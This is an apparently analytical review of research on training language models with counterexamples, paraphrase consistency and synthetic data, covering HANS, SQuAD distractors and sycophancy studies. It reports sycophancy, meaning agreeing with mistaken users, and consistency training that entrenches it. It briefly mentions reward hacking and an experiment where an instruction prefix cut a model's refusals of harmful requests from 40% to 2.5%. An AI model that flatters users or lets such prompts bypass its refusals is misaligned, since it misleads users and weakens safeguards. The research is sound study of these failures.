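In the published figures, average accuracy across all thirty withheld templates rose from 12% to 56% on non-entailed cases and fell from about 98% to 73% on entailed cases. Overall accuracy therefore rose from about 55% to 64%.

The individual figures are also noisy. BERT scored 0% on subject-object swaps before the extra training, but that figure came from a single run, and the average over 100 later runs was 19%.

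McCoy and colleagues then tried an outside dataset built on comparatives, which HANS doesn't contain. A short pair might be "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" / "the dog is not more nasty than the cat", and long pairs add adjectives and phrases. With all thirty HANS templates in training, BERT's accuracy on short non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73%, but on long ones it rose only from 26% to 33%. Accuracy on entailed pairs stayed at 100%, so the gain didn't come from rejecting all high-overlap pairs. McCoy and colleagues suspect that accuracy improved less on long sentences because most HANS sentences are short. If so, BERT had learned something about word order but applied it mainly to sentences that resembled its training examples.

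### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) set out to distinguish two possible reasons why BERT fails on HANS. Under the missed connection hypothesis, BERT can already work out who did what to whom, but MNLI has too few examples showing that this matters for inference. Under the representational inadequacy hypothesis, pretraining did not give BERT the grammatical knowledge it needs.

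The hypotheses predict different results from counterexample training. If BERT has the knowledge and doesn't use it, a few examples of one construction should be enough, and the improvement should spread to other constructions. If it lacks the knowledge, it will need many examples of each construction, and training on one will do little for the rest.

Min and colleagues took MNLI sentences such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and swapped subject and object to get "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They paired each original sentence with its swapped version and labelled the pair as non-entailed. Some of these labels were wrong, since "The buyer met the seller" usually means that the seller met the buyer. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 pairs to MNLI and trained BERT 15 times on each version. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

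On the non-entailed overlap cases in HANS, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 46% with 101 added pairs, 71% with 405 and 73% with 1,215. Adding control pairs, in which both sentences had their words in random order and the label was random, didn't help, so showing BERT that word order can vary wasn't enough.

The overall figure of 73% includes subject-object swaps, which are the construction BERT trained on. The results for the other constructions are better evidence. These are the averages with no added pairs and with 1,215:

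| HANS construction | Non-entailed, before → after | Entailed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 19% → 100% | – |
| Prepositional phrase | 41% → 89% | 100% → 86% |
| Relative clause | 33% → 83% | 99% → 89% |
| Conjunction | 45% → 81% | 83% → 66% |
| Passive | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% |

For prepositional phrases and relative clauses, the gains were much larger than the losses. Relative clauses had already reached 77% with only 405 pairs. Training on one construction helped BERT with others, even though the added set was about a thousandth the size of MNLI. This is good evidence for the missed connection hypothesis and counts against the idea that the model only memorised the added pattern.

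But after training with the inversions, BERT did worse on passives overall. It now accepted invalid passive inferences more often (87%) than valid ones (67%). A rule that rejects a hypothesis when its two nouns appear in the opposite order from the premise would have this effect, because valid passive inferences reverse the nouns and invalid ones don't. This rule would work perfectly on the inversion pairs, but it can't explain why BERT also improved on some sentences where the nouns keep their order. For example, "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" does not entail "The banker called the tourists".

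Training on passives didn't solve the problem either. Min and colleagues made another set of valid and invalid pairs by turning MNLI sentences into passives. After training on 1,215 of these examples, BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed passives in HANS was 1%, lower than with the inversions. The training examples put the passive in the hypothesis, while HANS puts it in the premise, so BERT may not have transferred what it learned from one direction to the other. Min and colleagues think BERT may lack the relevant knowledge of passives.

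The improvement also barely extended to the other two HANS heuristics. Accuracy on non-entailed subsequence cases rose from 5% to 23%, and on constituent cases from 13% to 18%.

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, found further support for the missed connection hypothesis by testing RoBERTa-large before it had any inference training. They turned each pair into a fill-in-the-blank prompt, such as "The actors that danced saw the author? ___, the actors saw the author", and compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes", "maybe" and "no". It got 62.6% of HANS right. After training on 512 MNLI examples per label, its MNLI accuracy rose from 51.1% to 84.3%, but its HANS accuracy fell to 54.8%, and to below 10% on non-entailed overlap cases. The model had partly resisted the overlap shortcut before learning it from MNLI.

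This suggests another way to fight shortcuts, which is to keep the model close to its pretrained state. Utama and colleagues trained it with the loss

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

where θᵢ are the model's current weights, θᵢ* are its pretrained weights, and α and λ control how strongly the second term discourages change. The model scored 60.2% on HANS and 82.7% on MNLI, so it kept most of its resistance for a small loss on the main task, without a single counterexample. However, its resistance was modest to begin with, since guessing would get 50% on HANS.

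### Distractors that move

A similar test in reading comprehension gave the clearest early case of a model learning the form of its counterexamples. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) used models that answered questions from SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. Jia and Liang added to the end of each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but answered a different one. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the added sentence was "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

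With these distractors, a model called BiDAF fell from about 76 to 35 on F1, a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words. After Jia and Liang retrained it with distractors added to the training paragraphs, it recovered to 70.4. But when they moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used a different list of fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

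Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, showed that more varied training examples could largely prevent this. They varied where the distractor appeared during training and drew the fake answers from a much larger set. They used a stronger model, which scored about 42 on both tests below before any training with distractors:

| Position of distractors in training | F1, distractor at the end | F1, distractor at the start |
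|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.2 | 79.8 |
| End | 79.5 | 52.0 |
| Middle | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Random | 76.3 | 77.4 |

In the third row, the model never saw a distractor at the start or end of a paragraph during training, yet its score rose by more than 30 points with distractors in either position. It can't have done this by ignoring the first or last sentence. Real answers also appear in the middle of paragraphs, so position was probably a poor guide to which sentence was false, and the model had to use something about the sentence itself.

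The choice of fake answers mattered less. A model trained with a fixed list lost about four points when the list changed, while a model trained with varied answers lost less than half a point. But every distractor came from the same basic procedure of altering the question and attaching a wrong answer. The results show that a model can learn to handle this kind of distractor wherever it appears, but not that it would resist one written differently.

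### Inoculation and its three outcomes

Developers often want to know whether a failure on a challenge set comes from the model or from its training data. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed training the model briefly on some of the challenge examples and then testing it on both the challenge set and the original data. They distinguish three outcomes:

1. The model catches up on the challenge set and keeps its original accuracy. The original training data probably lacked such examples.
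2. Neither score changes. The model probably can't handle the challenge.
3. Accuracy on the original data falls, whatever happens on the challenge set. The two datasets probably differ in some systematic way, such as in their label proportions or surface cues.

Liu and colleagues applied this to two inference models from before BERT. They tested the models on the "and false is not true" negation set, which Huang and colleagues also used, and on a similar set that adds "and true is true". With 100 examples from either set, the stronger model closed over 90% of the gap without losing accuracy on MNLI, which is the first outcome. It closed almost none of the gap on a set with spelling errors, which is the second outcome.

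On a set of number problems, the same model closed the whole gap with 100 examples but lost accuracy on MNLI. Liu and colleagues doubted that it had learned arithmetic so quickly, and found that three simple rules correctly label over 80% of this challenge set. For instance, about 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are labeled "neutral".

The first outcome is easy to over-interpret for the same reason. Every item in the negation set ends with the same five words, so a model can close the gap by learning to ignore that phrase, which would not show how it handles "not" elsewhere. Liu and colleagues conclude only that the gap is easy to repair, and they did not test whether the repair carries over to other negations.

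Inoculation can also reduce one kind of error in larger models while increasing another. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) gave RoBERTa-large 100 to 300 extra examples for the task of judging whether a statement follows from a table. Accuracy on counterfactual tables rose, but accuracy on the original test sets fell.

In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) studied the question inoculation leaves open. They trained BERT on one kind of example and varied the test set along one dimension at a time. For number problems, they wrote pairs such as "My marriage, despite much frustration, lasted more than 7 years" and "My marriage, despite much frustration, lasted more than 2 years", along with contradictory and neutral versions.

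When Rozen and colleagues kept the test templates out of training, BERT's accuracy rose from about 40% to a good level after 10,000 examples and was nearly perfect after 100,000. By Liu and colleagues' standard, the problem was a gap in the data, if we set aside a loss of up to 6.5% on MNLI. But Rozen and colleagues then used the same templates in training and testing, and changed the numbers instead. They trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299. After 20,000 examples, accuracy was still below 70% and had stopped improving.

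So BERT could handle new sentences but not new numbers. Rozen and colleagues suggest that it mostly memorised which number was larger in each pair. There are only 400 ordered pairs of numbers between 30 and 49, so 20,000 examples could easily cover all of them. Withholding templates did not reveal this shortcut because it depended on the numbers in the slots, and the new templates were filled with numbers BERT had already seen.

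The results were nearly the opposite on the other task, which involved sentences like "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". BERT did well on verbs it hadn't seen in training, but it did worse on complex sentences when trained on simple ones than when trained on complex ones. A developer therefore can't withhold one dimension and assume that the results apply to the others.

The success with new verbs may also have a simpler explanation. Rozen and colleagues created contradictions by leaving out the thing given, as in "The allies across the sea have promised to lend Italy", whereas the entailed hypotheses always keep it. A model might recognise these contradictions from the odd wording of the hypothesis alone, whatever the verb. A hypothesis-only baseline would show how accurately a model can do this.

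### Sentence patterns as cues in larger models

The models in these experiments are small and old, and larger models know far more before they see a counterexample. Larger models can still learn sentence patterns as cues. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on about 21,600 examples based on facts from Wikipedia. They gave each type of fact its own sequence of parts of speech. Facts about countries, for example, appeared in sentences such as "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They then tested the models on the same facts, written in the pattern used for another type, such as facts about genre.

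| Prompt | Accuracy of the 13B model, usual pattern | Another type's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Training wording | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Paraphrase in a new pattern | 84% | 50% |
| Random words in the same pattern | 13% | 24% |

The 13-billion-parameter model did no better than the 1-billion-parameter one when the pattern changed, and both scored about 40% with the training wording. The larger model also gave the expected answer just as often when antonyms reversed the prompt's meaning. But it usually failed with random words, so it wasn't relying only on the order of parts of speech.

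The set-up exaggerates the problem in one respect. Shaib and colleagues deliberately made the wording vague, so that a sentence states only that two things are related. If a prompt states that Paris "shares an established relationship with" something, France is one of many reasonable answers. The sentence pattern was therefore almost the only sign of which relationship the question was about. The experiment shows that a pretrained model readily learns such a cue, but not that it will rely on the cue instead of the words when the words make the question clear.

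Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models. On a tweet sentiment task, GPT-4o scored 69% with synonym versions of its "in-domain" templates and 36% with synonym versions of the others. But they didn't know which templates GPT-4o had seen in training, so they counted a template as in-domain for an item if the model had answered that item correctly with it. A model will do better on close copies of prompts it has already got right. Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o results speculative, and this sorting method is another reason to give those results little weight.

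A more practical effect appeared in refusals. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when a standard instruction from its reasoning data preceded each request. With a version of the instruction that used synonyms but kept the grammatical pattern, the model still refused 35.7% of the time. So in this case the exact words seem to have mattered more than the syntax.

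*Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial, 2025) tests whether models learn the meaning of a sentence pattern or only associate the pattern with an answer. In "She hammered the metal flat", the hammering makes the metal flat. "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" has the same grammatical form, but the burying doesn't make the scholars alive, so a model has to use more than form to understand both sentences.

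They generated inference examples for eight constructions from templates and kept the test verbs out of training. They then tested the models on two sets that other researchers had written by hand. One set covers the same constructions, and the other includes sentences that share their form but differ in meaning:

| Model | Same constructions, before → after | Same form, different meaning, before → after |
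|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% → 66% | 33% → 39% |
| Mistral 8B | 49% → 63% | 36% → 37% |
| GPT-4o (three examples in the prompt) | 88% → 91% | 64% → 65% |

The two smaller models improved on the first set, whose text didn't come from the template generator, so they learned something useful beyond the templates. But they remained close to the 33% expected from guessing on the second set, where people score 83%. This may be because the training data included examples of one construction but none of another that can have the same form. Similarly, BERT learned to give every passive the same answer when the HANS examples it was trained on contained only one kind of passive. Mackintosh and colleagues also found that many of their generated examples were repetitive and easy to label, which may have limited what the models could learn. Their results don't show whether training on both meanings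 would fix the problem.

New sentence patterns usually contain familiar words, and transfer may depend on those words. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) trained language models on one language and then on a second. When the first-language data included examples that clearly favoured a rule based on grammatical structure, the models were more likely to use such a rule in the second language if the two languages shared a vocabulary. The effect almost disappeared when they shared no words. When both languages were English and shared about 1,000 words, the effect was missing early in the second stage of training but had fully recovered by the end.

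In the HANS experiments, the withheld templates use much the same nouns and verbs as the training templates, so part of BERT's success with new patterns could depend on having seen "judge" and "actor" in counterexamples. This doubt applies less to the inversions by Min and colleagues, because they came from ordinary MNLI sentences about such things as art collections, and training on them still improved performance on HANS.

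## Training on paraphrases for consistent answers

Unlike counterfactual pairs, paraphrases teach a model only what to ignore. They contain no information about which changes should alter its answer.

Much recent work goes further and drops the correct answers as well, training the model only to agree with itself. Researchers call this consistency training. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general loss as

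$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\left[\,d\big(f(x,\tau_1),\, f(x,\tau_2)\big)\right]$$

where x is a question, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it, f is the model's output or some of its internal activations, and d is a distance between the two results. A model that responds identically to every prompt has a loss of zero. In practice, most methods avoid this outcome by using the model's own earlier responses as a fixed target. The quality of those responses then limits what the training can achieve. A model that becomes perfectly consistent with its answers to the plain prompts will score exactly as well on the reworded prompts as it did on the plain ones.

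### From a clean prompt to a training target

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tried to stop GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, from being swayed by hints in the prompt. Their method has three steps:

1. The model gets an ordinary multiple-choice question, for example about how an oil spill affects plants. It reasons step by step and picks A.
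2. The developer adds a hint to the same question, such as a user's remark that the answer might be B. The hint points to an option chosen at random.
3. The developer trains the model to produce the reasoning and answer from step 1 when it sees the prompt from step 2.

Nobody checks whether A is correct. The random choice in step 2 makes the hint right some of the time. If the hint were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, which would only reverse the cue.

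Chua and colleagues used 10,000 such pairs, half of them without the written reasoning, and mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions. As a control, they trained the same model on its own answers to clean prompts. They used new question sets to measure how much more often a model picked a particular wrong answer when the prompt was biased toward it. For the "Are you sure?" and option-order tests, they counted how often the model changed its answer.

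| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Worked example with a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Black square that marked correct answers in the examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
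| Average of all eight cues absent from training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The training therefore helped with several cues that the model hadn't been trained on, although the control accounts for nearly a third of the average drop. The full training set put 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion, plus a negated version, in different places, and reduced the effect of the untrained cues by 37%. With a single wording, the effect fell by only 20%.

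The gains did not extend to rewordings of the question itself. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each question, and the spread of the model's answers was measured as entropy, where zero means that every paraphrase got the same answer. Entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, and the control also scored 1.10. So GPT-3.5 had learned to disregard several kinds of added material that pushed it towards an answer, but it was still just as sensitive to the wording of the question. Its accuracy without hints did not improve either. It got 61.5% of the questions right after training, compared with 62.9% before training and 61.1% for the control.

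### Matching activations instead of answers

The target can also be the model's internal state. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced activation consistency training, which uses the loss

$$\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\right\|^2\right]$$

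Here h is the model's activation at word position t and layer l, θ is its current weights, and θ_init is its weights before this training. The wrapped prompt is the clean one with a cue added. The loss covers only the text that both prompts share at the end. If the wrapped prompt begins "I like answer A, but what do you think?", the shared text is the question and its options, and the model learns to process them as if the opinion weren't there.

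Irpan and colleagues first tested the idea without training, by copying the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as it processed the wrapped prompt. This raised the rate at which the model avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Training raised it only to 64%.

Across four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, activation training reduced sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) about as much as Chua and colleagues' method, which trains on answers. The two methods seem to work differently. In Gemma 3 4B, training on answers made the model less sycophantic but pushed its activations for the two prompts further apart.

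These tests used questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions that wasn't part of the training data. But the cue was the same as in training, a user suggesting an answer, so the results show transfer to new questions and not to new kinds of cue. The suggestion was also always wrong in the test, so a model that avoided the user's choice would get a perfect sycophancy score. Measuring its accuracy on questions without suggestions would not reveal this. In the training prompts Irpan and colleagues describe, the user also preferred a wrong answer, so the training could have rewarded avoiding the user's choice.

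*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to two other parts of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. One version matches attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. The other matches activations in the MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Across five open models, attention matching cut the effect of sycophancy cues to about 2% of its original size on average, and MLP matching cut it to 19%. Both did much better than training on answers.

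However, no method worked on a different sycophancy benchmark, from Anthropic. This failure, after a 98% reduction on the other test, suggests that the models learned to resist a particular form of user pressure. The training transferred better within one kind of prompt. After training on prompts with biographical facts about Hitler, Gemma 3 27B stopped answering as if it were Hitler and stopped taking on the identities of 43 other people and characters. Both MLP matching and training on answers had this effect.

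Transfer between behaviours could also be harmful. Gautam and colleagues had a user reject every reply over 20 turns, while a judge model rated how frustrated the replies sounded from 0 to 10. Training against sycophancy with MLP matching raised Gemma's average frustration score from 4.50 to 5.91. Training on calm answers to the same kind of rejection lowered the score to 0.54 but left sycophancy at 94% of its original level. Each of these transfer results comes from one model, so the exact numbers may not hold for others.

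### Agreement across task instructions

The methods so far need a clean prompt that produces a trustworthy answer. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) instead treats all phrasings equally and takes a vote across the answers they produce. It uses 4 to 15 templates for each of 11 datasets. The templates change the instructions and how the answer options are written, but not the facts of the example. For an inference task, one template might ask whether the hypothesis is "true, false or neither" and another whether it "follows from" the premise.

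If more than half of the templates lead to the same answer, that answer becomes the training label for all of them. A second loss term pulls the probabilities from templates that produce a different answer or low confidence towards those from the majority templates with the highest confidence. Training skips examples without a majority.

For Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, agreement rose by 11.62 percentage points on average. Agreement here is the chance that two randomly chosen templates lead to the same answer. Accuracy, measured as the mean F1 over templates, rose by 8.94 points. Training on the majority label alone gave nearly the same gains (11.68 and 8.36), so the second term added little. The results varied widely by dataset:

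| Dataset | F1 of the majority answer before training | Agreement, before → after | Mean F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze: choose a story's ending | 89.2 | 85.2 → 97.3 | 85.4 → 96.3 |
| RTE: inference with two labels | 83.1 | 85.1 → 93.4 | 77.9 → 81.6 |
| ANLI, first round | 66.9 | 52.3 → 78.9 | 39.2 → 58.4 |
| HellaSwag: choose a continuation | 37.8 | 50.9 → 77.0 | 35.4 → 70.3 |
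| WSC: what does a pronoun refer to? | 38.7 | 74.3 → 75.2 | 42.4 → 41.7 |
| WiC: does a word have the same sense twice? | 1.2 | 85.0 → 87.0 | 11.5 → 10.0 |

On WSC and WiC, the majority answer was often wrong, and the model became slightly more consistent and slightly less accurate. WiC is the extreme case, where an F1 near zero on a yes/no task probably means that the model gave almost every item the same answer, whatever the template. HellaSwag doesn't fit the pattern, since the trained model did far better than the majority labels it learned from. This may be partly because Hejabi and colleagues used F1 on labelled validation data to choose which version of each model to keep, so correct answers influenced the outcome.

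They also tested on templates withheld from training. For RTE, they trained on five templates and tested on the other five. For the three rounds of ANLI, which has 15 templates, they trained on five or ten and tested on the last five. Agreement and F1 on the withheld templates generally improved with more training templates, apart from a small drop on ANLI's third round with ten. They report a further gain with 15, but that run must have included the test templates, so it isn't evidence of transfer.

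The improvement also carried over to other datasets. When the model was trained on one dataset and tested on another, F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations and agreement rose in 64. This is better evidence than the single-cue sycophancy tests, because new datasets come with new instructions. But all the templates are tidy classification prompts, and none of these tests reworded the text of the examples.

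Yu and colleagues found that training a small model on paraphrases improved it, even on paraphrases from generators not used in training. Rewording a question can still make much larger models answer wrongly. When the team tested GPT-5 on questions it had already answered correctly, it got at least one of five paraphrases wrong for 17.6% of those in PopQA and 14.6% of those in TruthfulQA, two sets of factual questions.

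### When a model agrees with its own mistakes

A small calculation shows why voting helps in some cases and hurts in others. Suppose that each of five phrasings independently gives the right answer with probability p. The chance that the majority is right is

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

The majority is right 68% of the time if p is 0.6, but only 32% of the time if p is 0.4. A model trained to follow the vote would become fully consistent in both cases, but less accurate in the second. In practice, models tend to repeat the same mistakes across phrasings, which makes both the gain and the loss smaller.

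Africa and Mani looked for this kind of damage by giving models a known fault and then applying consistency training. They used seven open models with up to 70 billion parameters, four faults and seven training methods. To create sycophancy, they trained models on about 20 problems in which a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. When users later gave wrong answers, the models agreed with them 77.6% of the time on average.

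Five of the methods have the model generate new answers, choose or revise some of them, and train on the result. The other two are by Chua and colleagues and by Irpan and colleagues. The control trains on one answer per prompt, without selection.

| Training method | Average change in sycophancy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Keep the most confident of three answers | +4.2 |
| Generate answers in three ways and keep the best-ranked | −1.7 |
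| Keep answers that agree across formats | +4.2 |
| Revise a draft answer | +7.8 |
| Score its own answer | +6.0 |
| Match answers to clean prompts | +10.0 |
| Match activations on clean prompts | +18.8 |
| Control: one answer, no selection | −0.7 |

Sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs. Reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, usually became weaker, as did broadly harmful behaviour that had developed from training on risky financial advice. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a stable habit. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied a great deal.

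The fourth fault was reliance on a surface cue. The models had learned from restaurant reviews to treat the word "ambiance" as a sign of a positive opinion. Consistency training had no systematic effect on this shortcut, weakening it in about half of 173 runs. That makes sense for the five methods that generate new answers, since they never remove "ambiance" from a review.

The rise in sycophancy came mostly from one model. For the five answer-generating methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 4.2 points across the five smaller models. It rose by 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, a base model (one not trained as an assistant), and fell by 0.2 points in its instruction-tuned version, which implies an average rise of only about 0.5 points in the other three. Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning protects against the effect. But two of the other three models, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B,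 appear to be base models as well, so something else about Llama may explain the difference.

The two largest increases, from matching answers and activations, are also doubtful. Models trained with these methods scored 26% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, while models trained with the answer-generating methods scored about 52%. A model that can no longer work out a greatest common divisor may agree with the user because it has no answer of its own. Africa and Mani offer another explanation, that the models' answers to clean prompts were often already sycophantic. But their example of a clean prompt asks for the divisor without mentioning anyone's opinion, so it is hard to see how an answer to it could be sycophantic.

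They also prove that generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score makes the fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and that choosing from more answers makes this worse. Selection helps if higher-scoring answers are less likely to show the fault. A developer can check this before training by grouping a sample of answers by score and counting the faults in each group. In these experiments, the fault rate mostly differed little between groups, so selection by score can't explain most of the changes.

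I therefore consider the size of the entrenchment effect uncertain, but the risk follows from the loss, which is computed without the correct answer. Consistency training is most useful when a model usually gets the plain question right and a known distraction makes it answer wrongly. It is a poor choice when the model is wrong in the same way under every phrasing, because there is no better answer to copy.

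### Missing an edit that changes the meaning

A model trained to ignore wording might also ignore a small edit that changes the answer. It should give the same answer to "Which planet is the largest?" and "What is the biggest planet?", but not to "Which planet is the second largest?" The methods above differ in how much they encourage this mistake. Adding a user's opinion or changing the instructions leaves the question itself intact, so neither directly trains the model to overlook "second" in a question. The more obvious risk is that the model will overlook something relevant the user says around the question, such as "Use 3 as the value of pi."

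Chua and colleagues found some evidence that consistency training might teach models to ignore too much. On tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes, its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% after training. Its score on a general test of following instructions did not fall (8.35 before and 8.41 after), though it was 8.25 after training without ordinary instructions in the mix. So a model can follow most instructions as well as before and still get worse at tasks where the user's odd wording matters. Irpan and colleagues warn of the same risk, and they don't consider their own checks exhaustive.

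Hejabi and colleagues checked whether their training had made the model represent examples with different labels more similarly. On RTE, the average distance between the two labels' representations rose slightly, from 0.028 to 0.032, while examples with the same label moved closer together. This rules out a general collapse of the distinction between labels. But RTE examples with different labels also differ in many other ways, so the model could keep the two groups apart and still miss a one-word change.

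Paraphrases of the question carry a greater risk, because some of them change its meaning. Yu and colleagues had several models paraphrase TruthfulQA questions and used a judge model to check whether the meaning was preserved. Qwen2.5-3B preserved it in only 64.7% of cases. Qwen3-8B preserved it in 98.7%, but largely by making near-copies, which teach a model little about new wording. DeepSeek-V3 preserved it in 96.4% with much more varied wording. If a developer keeps the original answer for a paraphrase whose meaning has changed, training directly rewards the model for ignoring the change.

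Filtering out bad paraphrases removes that error, but the remaining data still contain no edits that should change the answer. Counterfactual pairs would supply them. To see whether the training did harm, a developer can run the same contrast sets before and after it and count how often the model keeps its old answer when the correct one has changed.

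## Training models not to defer to the user's opinion

Developers can also use counterexamples to reduce sycophancy, by training a model on questions where the user's opinion doesn't predict the right answer. Models trained this way agree with mistaken users less often, but in several experiments they also became less likely to accept corrections from users who were right or gave good evidence. Most of these methods train the model on known correct answers, unlike consistency training, which trains it on its own answers.

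### Random opinions about known facts

Later researchers often compare their methods with the one in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023). That study used PaLM, a family of Google models with up to 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM, the versions trained to follow instructions.

The researchers first asked the models questions with no agreed answer, about language technology, philosophy and politics, after a user had described their own views. The models often gave the user's view, and the larger ones did so more often. The rate rose by 19.8 percentage points between 8 and 62 billion parameters, and by another 10 between 62 and 540 billion. Instruction training raised it by 26 points in the smallest model. Without the user's description, the models showed no strong preference for the answers that would have matched it.

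They also wrote 2,500 false sums, such as "1 + 1 = 956446", by multiplying each true answer by a random number between 100,000 and a million. When the prompt gave no user opinion, all but the smallest Flan-PaLM model rejected nearly all of these sums. When a user named John Doe, a professor of mathematics, agreed with the sum, the models tended to accept it.

To reduce this deference, Wei and colleagues made training data in four steps:

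1. They took a labelled example from one of 17 public datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, and turned it into a claim. For a film review labelled positive, the true claim is '"This movie is great" is positive sentiment' and the false one is '"This movie is great" is not positive sentiment'.
2. They put the claim into a fixed template. The user gives a name and age, mentions being a professor with a PhD in linguistics, agrees or disagrees with the claim at random, and asks whether the model agrees.
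3. They removed the opinion from 100,000 of these prompts and tested each model on the claims alone. If a model got a claim wrong, they dropped it from that model's training set.
4. They trained each model for 1,000 steps on five parts of this data to one part ordinary instruction data.

If the user is right half the time, training favors neither following nor opposing them, as with the random hints that Chua and colleagues used.

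After training, the models matched the user's view on the opinion questions 4.7 to 10.0 percentage points less often. The drop was largest on the language-technology questions, whose wording resembles the training template, and smaller on philosophy and politics. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. Agreement with users slowly rose again after about 1,000 training steps.

The three larger models now rejected nearly all of the false sums even when the professor agreed with them, although the new training data contained no mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model now accepted every false sum.

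### A cue in the training claims

The training claims contain a surface cue that Wei and colleagues don't discuss. They built every claim from the dataset's correct label, so a claim is true if the template has "is" before the label and false if it has "is not". No claim uses a wrong label, as in '"This movie is great" is negative sentiment'. A model can therefore answer every training example by checking for "is not", without knowing anything about films or sentiment.

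The example prompts in the paper fit this rule. The correct response is to disagree that two near-identical questions about India are "not Duplicate" and that "In price soared oil" is "not Unacceptable Sentence", and to agree that a tweet about baseball facts "is Neutral Sentiment". The word "not" alone is a less reliable cue because some labels contain it, so a true claim can end in "is Not Entailment".

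This cue could explain why the smallest model accepted all the false sums. They don't contain "is not", so a model that rejects only claims with those words would accept them. Wei and colleagues instead attribute the result to the model being too small to know which training claims were true. It did little better than chance on them, so the filter in step 3 would have kept many lucky guesses. But a model that guesses should accept only about half of the false sums. The model is also unlikely to have become more deferential to the professor, because its agreement with users on the opinion questions fell by 8.8 points.

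The cue could also explain the filter's effect. When a model misjudges a claim, "is not" still indicates the right answer, so training on that claim rewards the model for following the cue instead of its own judgment. Once the filter removes such claims, following either one fits the remaining data. One of the 62-billion-parameter models rejected nearly all the false sums that the user endorsed after training with the filter, but behaved erratically after training without it. The smallest model accepted the sums either way. Wei and colleagues explain the benefit differently, arguing that a model can't learn that truth is independent of opinion unless it knows the truth. The cue's role is an inference from how they built the data, since none of their experiments tested it.

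The larger models' success is evidence that they did not rely mainly on the cue, which would have led them to accept the false sums. But they did not need to get better at judging sums to succeed. They already rejected nearly all of these sums when the user gave no opinion, so training only had to stop the professor's opinion from changing their answer.

They could also have passed by rejecting every sum. Wei and colleagues never tested true sums in the main experiment, because in early trials the models couldn't reliably recognise them even without a user's opinion. They suggest that it is harder to confirm that 49 + 48 is 97 than to see that it isn't two million. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether the models had a general tendency to reject sums. The table shows the answer that each rule would give:

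| Claim | User | Judges the claim | Follows the user | Looks for "is not" | Rejects every sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "… is not positive sentiment" | Agrees | Disagree | Agree | Disagree | – |
| "… is positive sentiment" | Disagrees | Agree | Disagree | Agree | – |
| "1 + 1 = 956446" | Agrees | Disagree | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| "1 + 1 = 2" (not tested) | Disagrees | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |

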